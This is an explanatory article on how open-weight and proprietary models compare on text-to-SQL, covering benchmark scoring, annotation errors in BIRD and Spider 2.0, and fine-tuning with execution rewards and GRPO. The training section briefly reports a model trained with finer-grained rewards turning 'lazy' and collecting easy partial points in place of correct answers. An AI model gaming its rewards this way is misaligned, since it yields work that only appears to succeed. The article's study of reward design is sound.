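# Open-weight and proprietary language models on specialised coding tasks

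## What is being compared

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, by predicting one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights and others keep them private, which determines who can run the model, who can change it, and whose machines it runs on.

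### Models, fine-tuning and providers

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, as far as the licence allows. A proprietary (or closed) model is available only through its owner's service or through clouds that the owner has licensed, and customers pay to use it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks both groups, makes the same distinction on its page *Open-weight models*. Licences vary among open-weight models. In a table of capability scores, Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as open weights without restriction and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open weights with restricted use. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as available through an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Some companies offer both kinds of model. OpenAI also has an open-weight model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba has open and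 closed versions of its Qwen models. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", as Fortune (2026) does, although developers seldom publish the training data.

A general-purpose model handles any kind of text, including code, and the strongest such models at a given date are the frontier models. A code-specialised model has had extra training on programming, sometimes on a single language or task. Specialised models can be proprietary or open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex is proprietary and covers programming in general. The database company Snowflake trained its open-weight model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, to write database queries.

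Specialised models are usually made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples or rewards from a particular task. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, from less computationally demanding methods that freeze most parameters and train a small added module. The alternative is prompting, which leaves the parameters alone and puts instructions and worked examples into each request. According to *A Survey on Employing Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL Tasks* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), prompting needs less data than fine-tuning but may give worse results. Anyone with the data and the computers can fine-tune an open-weight model as they please, whereas the owner of a proprietary model decides what customisation to sell. Amazon's Nova Forge service, for example,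 lets customers feed their own data into the training of Amazon's Nova models (Amazon, 2025).

An inference provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. The provider of a proprietary model is its owner or a licensed cloud. Anyone with enough hardware can provide an open-weight model, so several companies may sell the same one. For example, Epoch AI's table has one entry for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and another for the copy that the provider Fireworks runs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

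Users can also run an open-weight model without a provider. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on its own cloud servers, but it had to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models through their APIs. CAISI warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests of GLM-5.2 through other hosts might give different results.

### Turning a question into SQL

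Most business records sit in relational databases, which hold data in tables with named columns. SQL is the language in which people and programs query them. Text-to-SQL is the task of writing a SQL query that answers a question asked in ordinary words. A shop with two tables is enough to show how it works. One table records who placed each order, and the other records the price of each item in it:

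| orders.order_id | orders.customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ada |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Ada |

| items.order_id | items.price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 |

Someone asks: "Which customers have spent more than 100 in total?" The model receives that question together with the schema, the description of the tables and their columns:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
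  customer TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE items (
  order_id INTEGER REFERENCES orders(order_id),
  price INTEGER
);
```

It may also receive a few sample rows, or notes on what the columns mean. A correct reply is:

```sql
SELECT o.customer
FROM orders AS o
JOIN items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.customer
HAVING SUM(i.price) > 100;
```

The JOIN line links each item to its order and, through the order, to a customer. GROUP BY then gathers the rows of each customer, and HAVING keeps the customers whose item prices add up to more than 100. Ada has spent 140 and Ben 80, so the database returns Ada.

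Even here the model has to work out that "spent", which is not a column name, means a sum over items.price. It also has to link customers to prices, which are in different tables connected only by order_id, and recognise that "in total" means per customer, not per order. If the query grouped by o.order_id instead, the sums would be 90, 80 and 50, and the database would return nothing. That query is valid SQL, but it answers a different question. In a company's real database, the same choices arise among hundreds of columns, sometimes more than a thousand, many with names that mean little to an outsider.

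Dave and colleagues write the task down formally. Given a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system should produce the query

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

that is, the query to which the model assigns the highest probability given the question and the schema. Nothing in the formula makes the most probable query the right one. For that they set two further conditions: the query must be valid SQL, and its result must match the answer that the question implies. Fine-tuning works on the probabilities, and tries to move them towards queries that meet both conditions.

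Text-to-SQL counts as a structured task because its output, SQL, has a fixed grammar. A parser can reject a malformed query, and software can restrict the model, token by token, to continuations that keep the query valid. A program can also run the query and compare the rows it returns with those from a query known to be right, which is the idea behind the usual measure, execution accuracy. Nobody can check a letter of condolence or a market analysis that way. Dave and colleagues therefore place text-to-SQL nearer to translation into formal logic or code than to open-ended writing. The automatic check needs a trusted answer to compare with, because a wrong query, such as the one that groups by order, can also run without an error.

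### The general ranking in December 2026

On broad measures of ability, proprietary models lead. The most recent count comes from the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, expresses the lead in days, using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. These were the positions on 3 December 2026:

| Model | Score | First proprietary model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
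|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, proprietary) | 368 | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, best open-weight) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

yaroslavvb (2026), who made a similar chart in June, defines the gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?* as *D − T*, where *D* is the day the open-weight model came out and *T* is the first day any proprietary model had reached the same score or higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 64 days earlier. Raschka's other figure replaces *D* with the current date, so it grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. This is why it rose from 64 to 93 without any change in either model.

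The result is the time gap between an open-weight model and an older proprietary model. It does not measure the gap in score to the best proprietary model, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 31 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also covers only models that the public can use, so a laboratory may have privately reached a given score months earlier.

The Progress Index has to compare models that never took the same tests, so Artificial Analysis estimates it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty *b*, and sets the probability that the model solves the item at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting all the known results together puts every model and test on one scale, even when two models have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone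 for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a framework of this kind for tracking progress as old tests become too easy.

Other estimates of the lag differ a good deal. Epoch AI, on its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. It attributes the difference to developers of open-weight models training on material close to the public tests, or failing to filter those tests out of their training data. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a straight line through one index and found that the lag would vanish around 3 December 2026, but he did not trust this forecast. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same date, on a different index.

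### What an average hides

Dborin, whose company sells inference, then repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed at just under five months throughout, but the lag on the coding index shrank from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew. The average therefore misstated the coding lag by several months.

A single model can show the same spread. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level overall with GPT-5.2, a proprietary model six months older. On CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. On three sets of contest mathematics, these two models scored within three points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was ahead on one. Both were so close to full marks that those tests could hardly separate them.

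The order can reverse. When Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 came out in July, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's count, yet Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the proprietary Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted it ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the share probably overstates K3's strength, but neither model came close to leading on all of them.

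A general index can obscure a model's lead on a specialised task, partly because each test counts for only a small share of the score. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations, none of which tests text-to-SQL, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Coding makes up a quarter of the total, tested through changes to open-source software and command-line tasks. If the company added a text-to-SQL test at 5%, the smallest weight it now gives any evaluation, a model that led by 20 points on that test would gain one point on the index. Item response theory does not solve the problem, because it also sums up each model in one ability number, which describes a narrowly trained model badly.

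### The proprietary default

Buyers still mostly choose proprietary models. IWB Blog's *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) cites research by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, at an average price six times that of competing open models. Many of these buyers assume that a proprietary frontier model is the safe default, the choice least likely to turn out badly if they have not tested the alternatives on their own task. For SQL, they are inferring from the general ranking that a model ahead on most tasks should also write better queries.

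There are also practical reasons to choose a proprietary model. Customers have no servers to manage and can change course as the application develops. Fine-tuning requires good data, skilled people and a task stable enough to justify the effort, and many companies lack at least one of these. Jesse Zhang, whose customer-service company Decagon runs about 90% of its work on open models, still recommends the smartest general-purpose model for a new application, when nobody yet knows what the problem looks like.

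Executives give similar answers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. More than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models. Their chief information officers cited faster improvement, too few AI specialists in-house, and data security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

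Cloutier and colleagues kept Claude Fable 5 as their default for daily work even though they found that Kimi K3 may outscore it on a set of benchmarks they had compiled. They credit the tools Anthropic has built around the model, such as its programming assistant Claude Code, and regard benchmarks as an imperfect stand-in for real work.

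## How SQL benchmarks score an answer, and how often they are wrong

A text-to-SQL benchmark pairs each question with a gold query, a reference SQL query whose result counts as the right answer. When developers claim that one model writes better SQL than another, most of the scores they quote come from two such benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0. Both contain many annotation errors, which are mistakes in the question, its background notes, or the gold query.

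### BIRD and Spider 2.0

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, introduced BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions about 95 databases in fields from ice hockey to health care. All the databases run on SQLite, a small database program that needs no server. The questions fall into three parts:

| Part | Questions | Databases | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9,428 | 69 | public |
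| Development | 1,534 | 11 | public |
| Test | 1,789 | 15 | hidden |

The BIRD team designed the 15 test databases itself so that no model could have seen them in training. Researchers cannot see the test questions, so they do most of their own testing on the development set. In June 2024 the project announced Mini-Dev, a smaller selection of 500 questions, on its page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Two of the questions are duplicates, which leaves 498.

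Most BIRD questions come with short notes, which the benchmark calls external knowledge, that connect the words of the question to the contents of the database. In a basketball database, for example, a note explains that the column for a player's position records a center as "C". About 70% of the questions need such an explanation, and the model normally receives the notes along with the question. BIRD's own annotators answered 92.96% of the test questions correctly with the notes and 72.37% without them.

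*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses databases closer to those of a large company. Its 632 tasks cover six database systems, including the cloud services BigQuery and Snowflake. Each system has its own dialect of SQL, and about 86% of the tasks require functions specific to a dialect, such as those for dates, maps and statistics. In the full version, a model works as an agent, exploring a project's files and database and running queries until it has an answer. Two other versions, Lite and Snow, have 547 questions each and ask only for a SQL query. Snow runs entirely on Snowflake, while Lite mixes BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite. On average, Snow's databases have 812 columns and its gold queries have 162 words, compared with 54 columns and 31 words in BIRD.

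### Execution accuracy

Both benchmarks use execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{V}_n = V_n\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *V*ₙ is the result of the gold query for question *n*, and *V̂*ₙ is the result of the model's query. The term 𝟙 is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ or the model's query fails to run.

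The score also depends on what counts as a match. BIRD's official script compares results as sets of rows, ignoring row order and repeated rows. Li and colleagues chose this rule because their annotators disagreed about when a question calls for DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. A query that lists the top five students in the wrong order therefore still passes, although Li and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of BIRD's questions require a particular order. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, first scored 20 runs with a stricter rule that counted repeated rows. Rescoring the same answers with BIRD's rule, on clean copies of the databases, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 5.5 points. Beskorovainyi also found five development questions whose gold queries failed or exceeded the 30-second limit at least once, which limited the highest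 possible score to 99.67%.

A match shows only that two queries agree on one particular database. Suppose that someone asks for the average value of Ana's orders, and that Ana has placed two orders with one item each, priced 30 and 50. The gold query adds up each order and then averages the totals:

```sql
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (
  SELECT SUM(i.price) AS total
  FROM orders AS o
  JOIN items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
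  WHERE o.customer = 'Ana'
  GROUP BY o.order_id
) AS order_totals;
```

A model leaves out the grouping and averages the prices of the items:

```sql
SELECT AVG(i.price)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.customer = 'Ana';
```

Both queries return 40, so the wrong one passes. If Ana's first order had a second item, priced 20, the item prices (30, 20 and 50) would average 33.3 and the order totals (50 and 50) would average 50, so the script would reject the wrong query.

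Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found this same mistake in a query that an open-weight model wrote during training. They measured how common false passes were with VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries would agree on every database up to a small size. Of the training queries that had matched the gold result, 32.8% on average failed this check. The rate of false passes on a benchmark may be different, and some queries may have failed the check only because of databases that would never occur in practice. Still, the rate was high enough that Zhu and Choi changed the training reward to catch such queries, as the next section describes.

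A good answer can also fail. In the shop example from the previous section, the question was which customers had spent more than 100, and the expected result was one row containing "Ada". A model that returns "Ada, 140" has added the total, which the person asking would probably like to see. BIRD's script scores this answer 0 because the rows differ. Spider 2.0's scripts check only the columns the question requires, so they should accept it.

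Other good answers fail because the question has more than one sensible reading. Zhu and Choi examined 64 answers marked wrong from their own trained model, on versions of BIRD's questions that experts had already corrected, and attributed 44 of them (69%) to ambiguity. One question asks about "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county. The model chose the city, but the gold query used the county. Another question asks for a lap time, which the model gave in minutes and seconds while the gold query returned milliseconds. Zhu and Choi had an interest in excusing their own model, so the share may be too high, but the model's answers in these two examples are reasonable.

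### How many questions contain errors

The scoring assumes that the gold query is right. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, tested that assumption on the 498 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev and on the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose gold queries are public. Their audit had three steps:

1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model received the question, the notes, the gold query and a description of the database. It ran up to 30 steps of checks against the database and then wrote a report on each question.
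2. Two of the auditors independently checked every question that the agent had flagged, running queries of their own and looking up definitions. All four auditors discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. The auditors searched other questions about the same databases for the errors they had found. For BIRD they also added errors from an earlier review by the company Arcwise.

They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). A question can have several errors, so the counts in this table add up to more than those totals:

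| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 | The query leaves out almost all of the last day of a date range |
| The query misreads the data | 152 | 44 | A question about a post's owner gets a query about people who edited it |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The query treats Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind as not having finished |
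| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | A "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables |

Both benchmark teams had taken care to prevent this. For BIRD, two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts settled the cases in which the results differed. Li and colleagues reasoned that two skilled people would seldom make the same mistake. But the annotators worked from the same descriptions of the data, and one description marked a column that separates schools from school districts as not useful. Anyone who relied on it would leave out the filter on that column, and the audit found this filter missing from five gold queries. Spider 2.0's team had at least three people review each question. The first reviewers found errors in 45% of the questions and the second in 5%, and the team then corrected these errors.

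The error rates depend on how strict the auditors are. Jin and Zhu counted a question as wrong if it had any of the four kinds of error, including an ambiguity that might never change a score. Arcwise had found errors in 161 of the same BIRD questions, or 32.3%. Jin and Zhu's audit probably missed some errors too, since the agent missed 23 of the 161 that Arcwise had found. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the result covers only the public gold queries, and the error rate among the other 426 could be higher or lower.

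### What the errors did to the leaderboard

To see whether the errors affected the comparison of systems, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 sets of notes, and for six questions they also changed the data so that a wrong query could no longer pass by chance. One of these asked which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorted the lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before two minutes. No recorded lap was long enough to expose the mistake, so they added an 11-minute lap.

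They then ran 16 systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and the corrected questions. The code for all 16 is public, but the models that they use may not be. Most are pipelines, in which several model calls work in stages, for example to choose tables, write a query, repair it and pick the best of several attempts. The average score rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, with very different effects on individual systems:

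| System | Model that writes the SQL | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | GPT-4o | 62 | 81 | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | GPT-4o | 64 | 81 | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| Alpha-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 65 | 78 | 5 | 3 |
| MAC-SQL | GPT-4o | 58 | 75 | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73 | 71 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | GPT-4o | 71 | 69 | 2 | 11 |
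| GSR | GPT-4o | 66 | 68 | 4 | 13 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | 15 | 16 |

No system moved by more than nine places. Some of the movement reflects how close the original scores were. Eight of the 16 systems scored between 58% and 62%, so a few points could move a system past many others. GSR gained two points but fell nine places because most of the others gained more.

Jin and Zhu measured the change in order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They calculated it for two pairs of rankings:

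- The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, also uncorrected. The sample therefore gave much the same order as the whole set.
- The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 questions after correction. With only 16 systems, a correlation that weak could easily arise between two unrelated rankings (p = 0.23).

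The systems and the questions' subjects were the same in the second comparison, so the drop to 0.32 comes mainly from the corrections.

Many of CHESS's gains came from answers that were already right. Correcting only the gold query changed the scoring of 12 of its answers from wrong to right, and 11 of those matched the corrected query. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, so the original gold query counted some items more than once. The fine-tuned model SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and lost both points when the gold queries were corrected.

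The corrections also changed which kind of model was ahead. Ten of the 16 systems write their SQL with OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o and six with open-weight models. On average, the open-weight systems scored higher on the original questions (63.5% to 61.7%) but lower on the corrected ones (66.7% to 72.8%). They also scored lower (67.0% to 72.4%) when people had corrected only the gold queries. One possible reason is that some of the open-weight systems learned from BIRD's training set, which contains similar errors. The effect varied, though, with two fine-tuned systems losing four points each and two others, CSC-SQL and OmniSQL, gaining seven and nine. These averages are a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and six systems are a small group. Still, a two-point lead on uncorrected BIRD questions is weak evidence that either kind of model is better.

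### The corrected sets and later revisions

Jin and Zhu also released two corrected versions of all 498 Mini-Dev questions, building on Arcwise's earlier work:

| Set | Gold queries changed | Questions changed | Notes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 132 | 88 | 97 |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The two sets differ most clearly on a question about which state special schools have the most pupils in "grades 1 through 12". The original note defined this as K-12, which is wrong because K-12 includes kindergarten. The gold query counted kindergarten and failed to exclude rows for school districts. Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects the query, changes the question to K-12 and removes the mistaken note. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the query, so the model still gets the poorly worded question and the mistaken note.

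Arcwise-Plat-SQL therefore tests both how well a system writes SQL and how well it handles confusing requests. Arcwise-Plat-Full removes most of the confusion, but Zhu and Choi attributed 20 of their model's 30 wrong answers on that set to the remaining ambiguity. They scored both sets by comparing rows in the usual way, so a wrong query can still match by luck.

Both sets also come from questions that have been public since 2023, so models may have seen the originals in training. Beskorovainyi checked the full development set for signs of memorisation and found that 4.2% to 5.6% of the answers from models released in 2024 matched the gold query exactly, ignoring spacing and capitalisation. That is too few to suggest that the models had memorised the whole set, but they could have learned from it in less obvious ways.

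The benchmark teams have also made corrections. In November 2025, BIRD (2025) released a version of its development set with clearer questions, tightened notes and corrected gold queries. The team also plans to add a setting in which models can ask for clarification. Not all researchers have moved to the new version. Beskorovainyi's October 2026 tests used the June 2024 package to keep the results comparable with earlier ones.

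Spider 2.0's team rewrote 71 of the 121 public Snow questions in July 2025. Jin and Zhu found that the rewrite reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six questions. Their audit used the 20 August version of the gold queries, which the team updated on 29 October 2025, so the 62.8% figure may not hold for the current version.

Spider 2.0 has a further problem, known as data drift. Lei and colleagues included tables that change daily, so the same query can return different rows from one month to the next. The company Emergence AI raised this problem in May 2026, and its *Spider2 Under the Microscope* proposes a more reproducible version called Spider2-E.

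### Sampling error

Even a perfect benchmark gives an uncertain score, because a different set of similar questions would give a slightly different result. If a system answers a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 91% on 498 questions, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 498) ≈ 0.0128, or about 1.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 88.5% to 93.5%. Zhu and Choi use the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores close to 100%. For this score it runs from 88.2% to 93.2%, so it is also about five points wide.

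Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If there are 30 such questions out of 498, and one system gets 21 of them right and the other nine, the first leads by 2.4 points, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level under McNemar's test. If the split is 20 to ten, the lead is two points and is not significant. Beskorovainyi used this test for comparisons on BIRD.

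Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. This is only partly true, because the 498 questions cover 11 databases, and a system that misunderstands one database may miss several questions about it. Beskorovainyi allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole databases instead of single questions. Two sizes of an open-weight model differed by 2.9 points on the full 1,534 questions, and the 95% interval for that difference included zero.

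### The human figure

Developers who claim human-level accuracy on BIRD usually mean matching the 92.96% that Li and colleagues reported. That score came from database engineers and students who had passed a SQL test and had written queries for the training and development sets, with experts correcting their mistakes. It is based on their first, unaided attempts at the test questions. The annotators then worked through the same questions again and settled disagreements with the experts to produce the gold queries.

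The figure is therefore for trained annotators who had spent months on BIRD's questions and knew its conventions, and an analyst new to the data might do worse. The annotators also helped produce the answers the team used to mark them, which could have raised their score. It is also uncertain whether the gold queries were right, since the audits covered the public questions and not the hidden test set.

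The human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's hidden test set, which has 1,789 questions about 15 databases. Zhu and Choi compare it with their model's score on Arcwise-Plat, which has 498 corrected questions about 11 other databases. They call the human score a proxy, but their statistical test treats it as exact. People might score higher on Arcwise-Plat because it has fewer errors, or lower because different experts, with different habits, corrected its answers.

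## How an open-weight model is trained to write SQL

A developer can teach an open-weight model to write SQL in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to predict reference answers token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own queries, and a program runs them, checks the results and assigns a reward. Developers often use supervised training to prepare a model for RLVR. Both methods depend on gold queries, so the annotation errors that distort benchmark scores can also harm training.

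### Supervised training on example pairs

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeS*, started with StarCoder, an open-weight model trained on more than 80 programming languages. SQL is only a tiny fraction of such training text, so the team continued the general training with 21.5 GB of text chosen for the task: 11 GB of SQL, 6 GB of ordinary language paired with code, and 4.5 GB of dialogue. To make some of the paired text, they extracted 458,000 valid SELECT queries from public code and had GPT-3.5 write a question for each. At this stage the model only learns to continue the text it is given.

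The second stage was fine-tuning on question–SQL pairs from BIRD and from Spider, the easier predecessor of Spider 2.0. A schema often doesn't show where a value is stored, so the input for each pair needed some preparation. For example, one BIRD question asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch, and "Jesenik" is a value in column a2 of the district table. CodeS searches the database for values that resemble words in the question and adds the match to the input. It also adds two sample values from each column and comments explaining cryptic names, such as pim for penalty minutes in an ice hockey database. A small classifier removes tables and columns that look irrelevant.

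The supply of pairs limited this approach. BIRD and Spider together have about 18,000 training pairs, and a model trained only on those does poorly on databases from other fields. Several of the CodeS researchers therefore had machines make the pairs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSQL*, generated 2,544,390 examples without human annotators, using open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They worked in four steps:

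1. **Databases.** A model received a table from the web, invented a business that might hold such data, and designed a database for it with about ten tables. A second request filled in missing columns and links between tables. This produced 16,583 databases.
2. **Queries.** For each database, a model wrote 300 queries at four levels of difficulty. Software removed those that failed, ran too long or repeated another query's structure, which left about half of the original five million.
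3. **Questions.** A model translated each query into several versions of a question, in one of nine styles that ranged from formal to vague. Software kept the version closest in meaning to all the others.
4. **Worked reasoning.** A model wrote several step-by-step solutions leading from the question to a query. Software ran the final queries and kept a solution from the largest group whose results agreed.

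The team wrote each query before its question because describing a finished query in English is easier than the reverse and produces fewer mismatched pairs. Some mismatches remained. The query at the end of the worked reasoning sometimes differed from the original query in step 2 and was often the better answer to the question. To check quality, the team had GPT-4o rate 1,000 of these examples and 1,000 from BIRD. The synthetic SQL scored 0.88 out of 1 for correctness, and BIRD's scored 0.77. These scores are only an AI model's judgment, and BIRD's error rate makes it an easy benchmark to beat.

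Supervised training then minimises a loss, which for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here *x* is the input (the schema and the question), *y* is the reference answer, *y*ₜ is its *t*-th token, and θ is the model's parameters. A reference token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to make the reference tokens more probable. In OmniSQL, the reference answer includes the worked reasoning as well as the query.

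To see what each kind of data contributed, Li, Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on different mixtures. These are its scores when it gives a single answer to each question:

| Training data | Average on nine test sets (%) | BIRD development set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as released) | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| Spider and BIRD, gold queries only | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Spider and BIRD with worked reasoning | 58.5 | 59.6 |
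| The same plus the synthetic examples | 61.2 | 63.9 |

Adding worked reasoning to about 18,000 pairs raised the average by 3.6 points, and adding 2.5 million synthetic examples raised it by a further 2.7. The synthetic examples helped most on unfamiliar data. On EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, they raised the score from 26.0% to 34.9%. The average rose less for larger models, by 8.4 points with 7 billion parameters, 2.9 with 14 billion and 2.4 with 32 billion.

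The weakness of supervised training is that the loss compares text and ignores what a query returns. In the shop example, a query that groups by order_id instead of customer differs from the gold query in very few tokens but returns the wrong answer. A query that lists the two tables in the opposite order differs in more tokens but returns the right answer.

### Rewards from running the query

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, trained Snowflake's model on results instead. For each training question the model writes 16 answers. A program runs every query and sets the reward:

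$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result matches the gold result} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the result is different} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is execution accuracy with a small bonus for valid SQL. Other developers use more complex rewards, which *Reward Blindness* (2026) groups into families. Composite rewards add points for choosing the right tables, sharing phrases with the gold query, using valid syntax and getting a favourable rating from another model. Graph-based rewards compare the structure of the generated query with that of the gold query, without running either.

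Yao and colleagues tried finer-grained rewards and found that they made the model "lazy", meaning that it collected easy partial points instead of producing correct answers. They also compared their simple reward with the composite reward used by Reasoning-SQL, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model and training only on BIRD. Their method scored 66.5% on the development set, and Reasoning-SQL scored 64.2%. The two systems also filtered the training data differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

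### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A reward is one number for a whole answer, and the training algorithm has to turn it into changes to billions of parameters. Arctic uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the answers to one question with each other. Each answer *i* gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

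Suppose that the model writes four answers. The first is right and earns 1. The second returns the right rows but fails a stricter check, which ReViSQL adds, and earns 0.8. The other two are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.456, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
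| 2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.99 |

The update then changes the parameters to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(r_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where *N* is the number of answers and *r*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the changed model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making answer 1 more probable increases *J*, and so does making answers 3 and 4 less probable. The clip function, which keeps *r*ᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, limits the size of each step. Arctic sets ε to 0.2, so there is nothing to gain from making answer 1 more than 1.2 times as probable or answer 3 less than 0.8 times as probable. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. After the update, the model is somewhat more likely to write queries like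 the first two and less likely to write queries like the others. It then answers more questions, and the cycle repeats.

As *SERL-SQL* (2026) points out, the update gives every token in an answer the same advantage, without identifying which part was good. The deciding column name is treated the same as a piece of formatting. The differences average out over many answers, but this signal is less precise than the token-by-token loss of supervised training.

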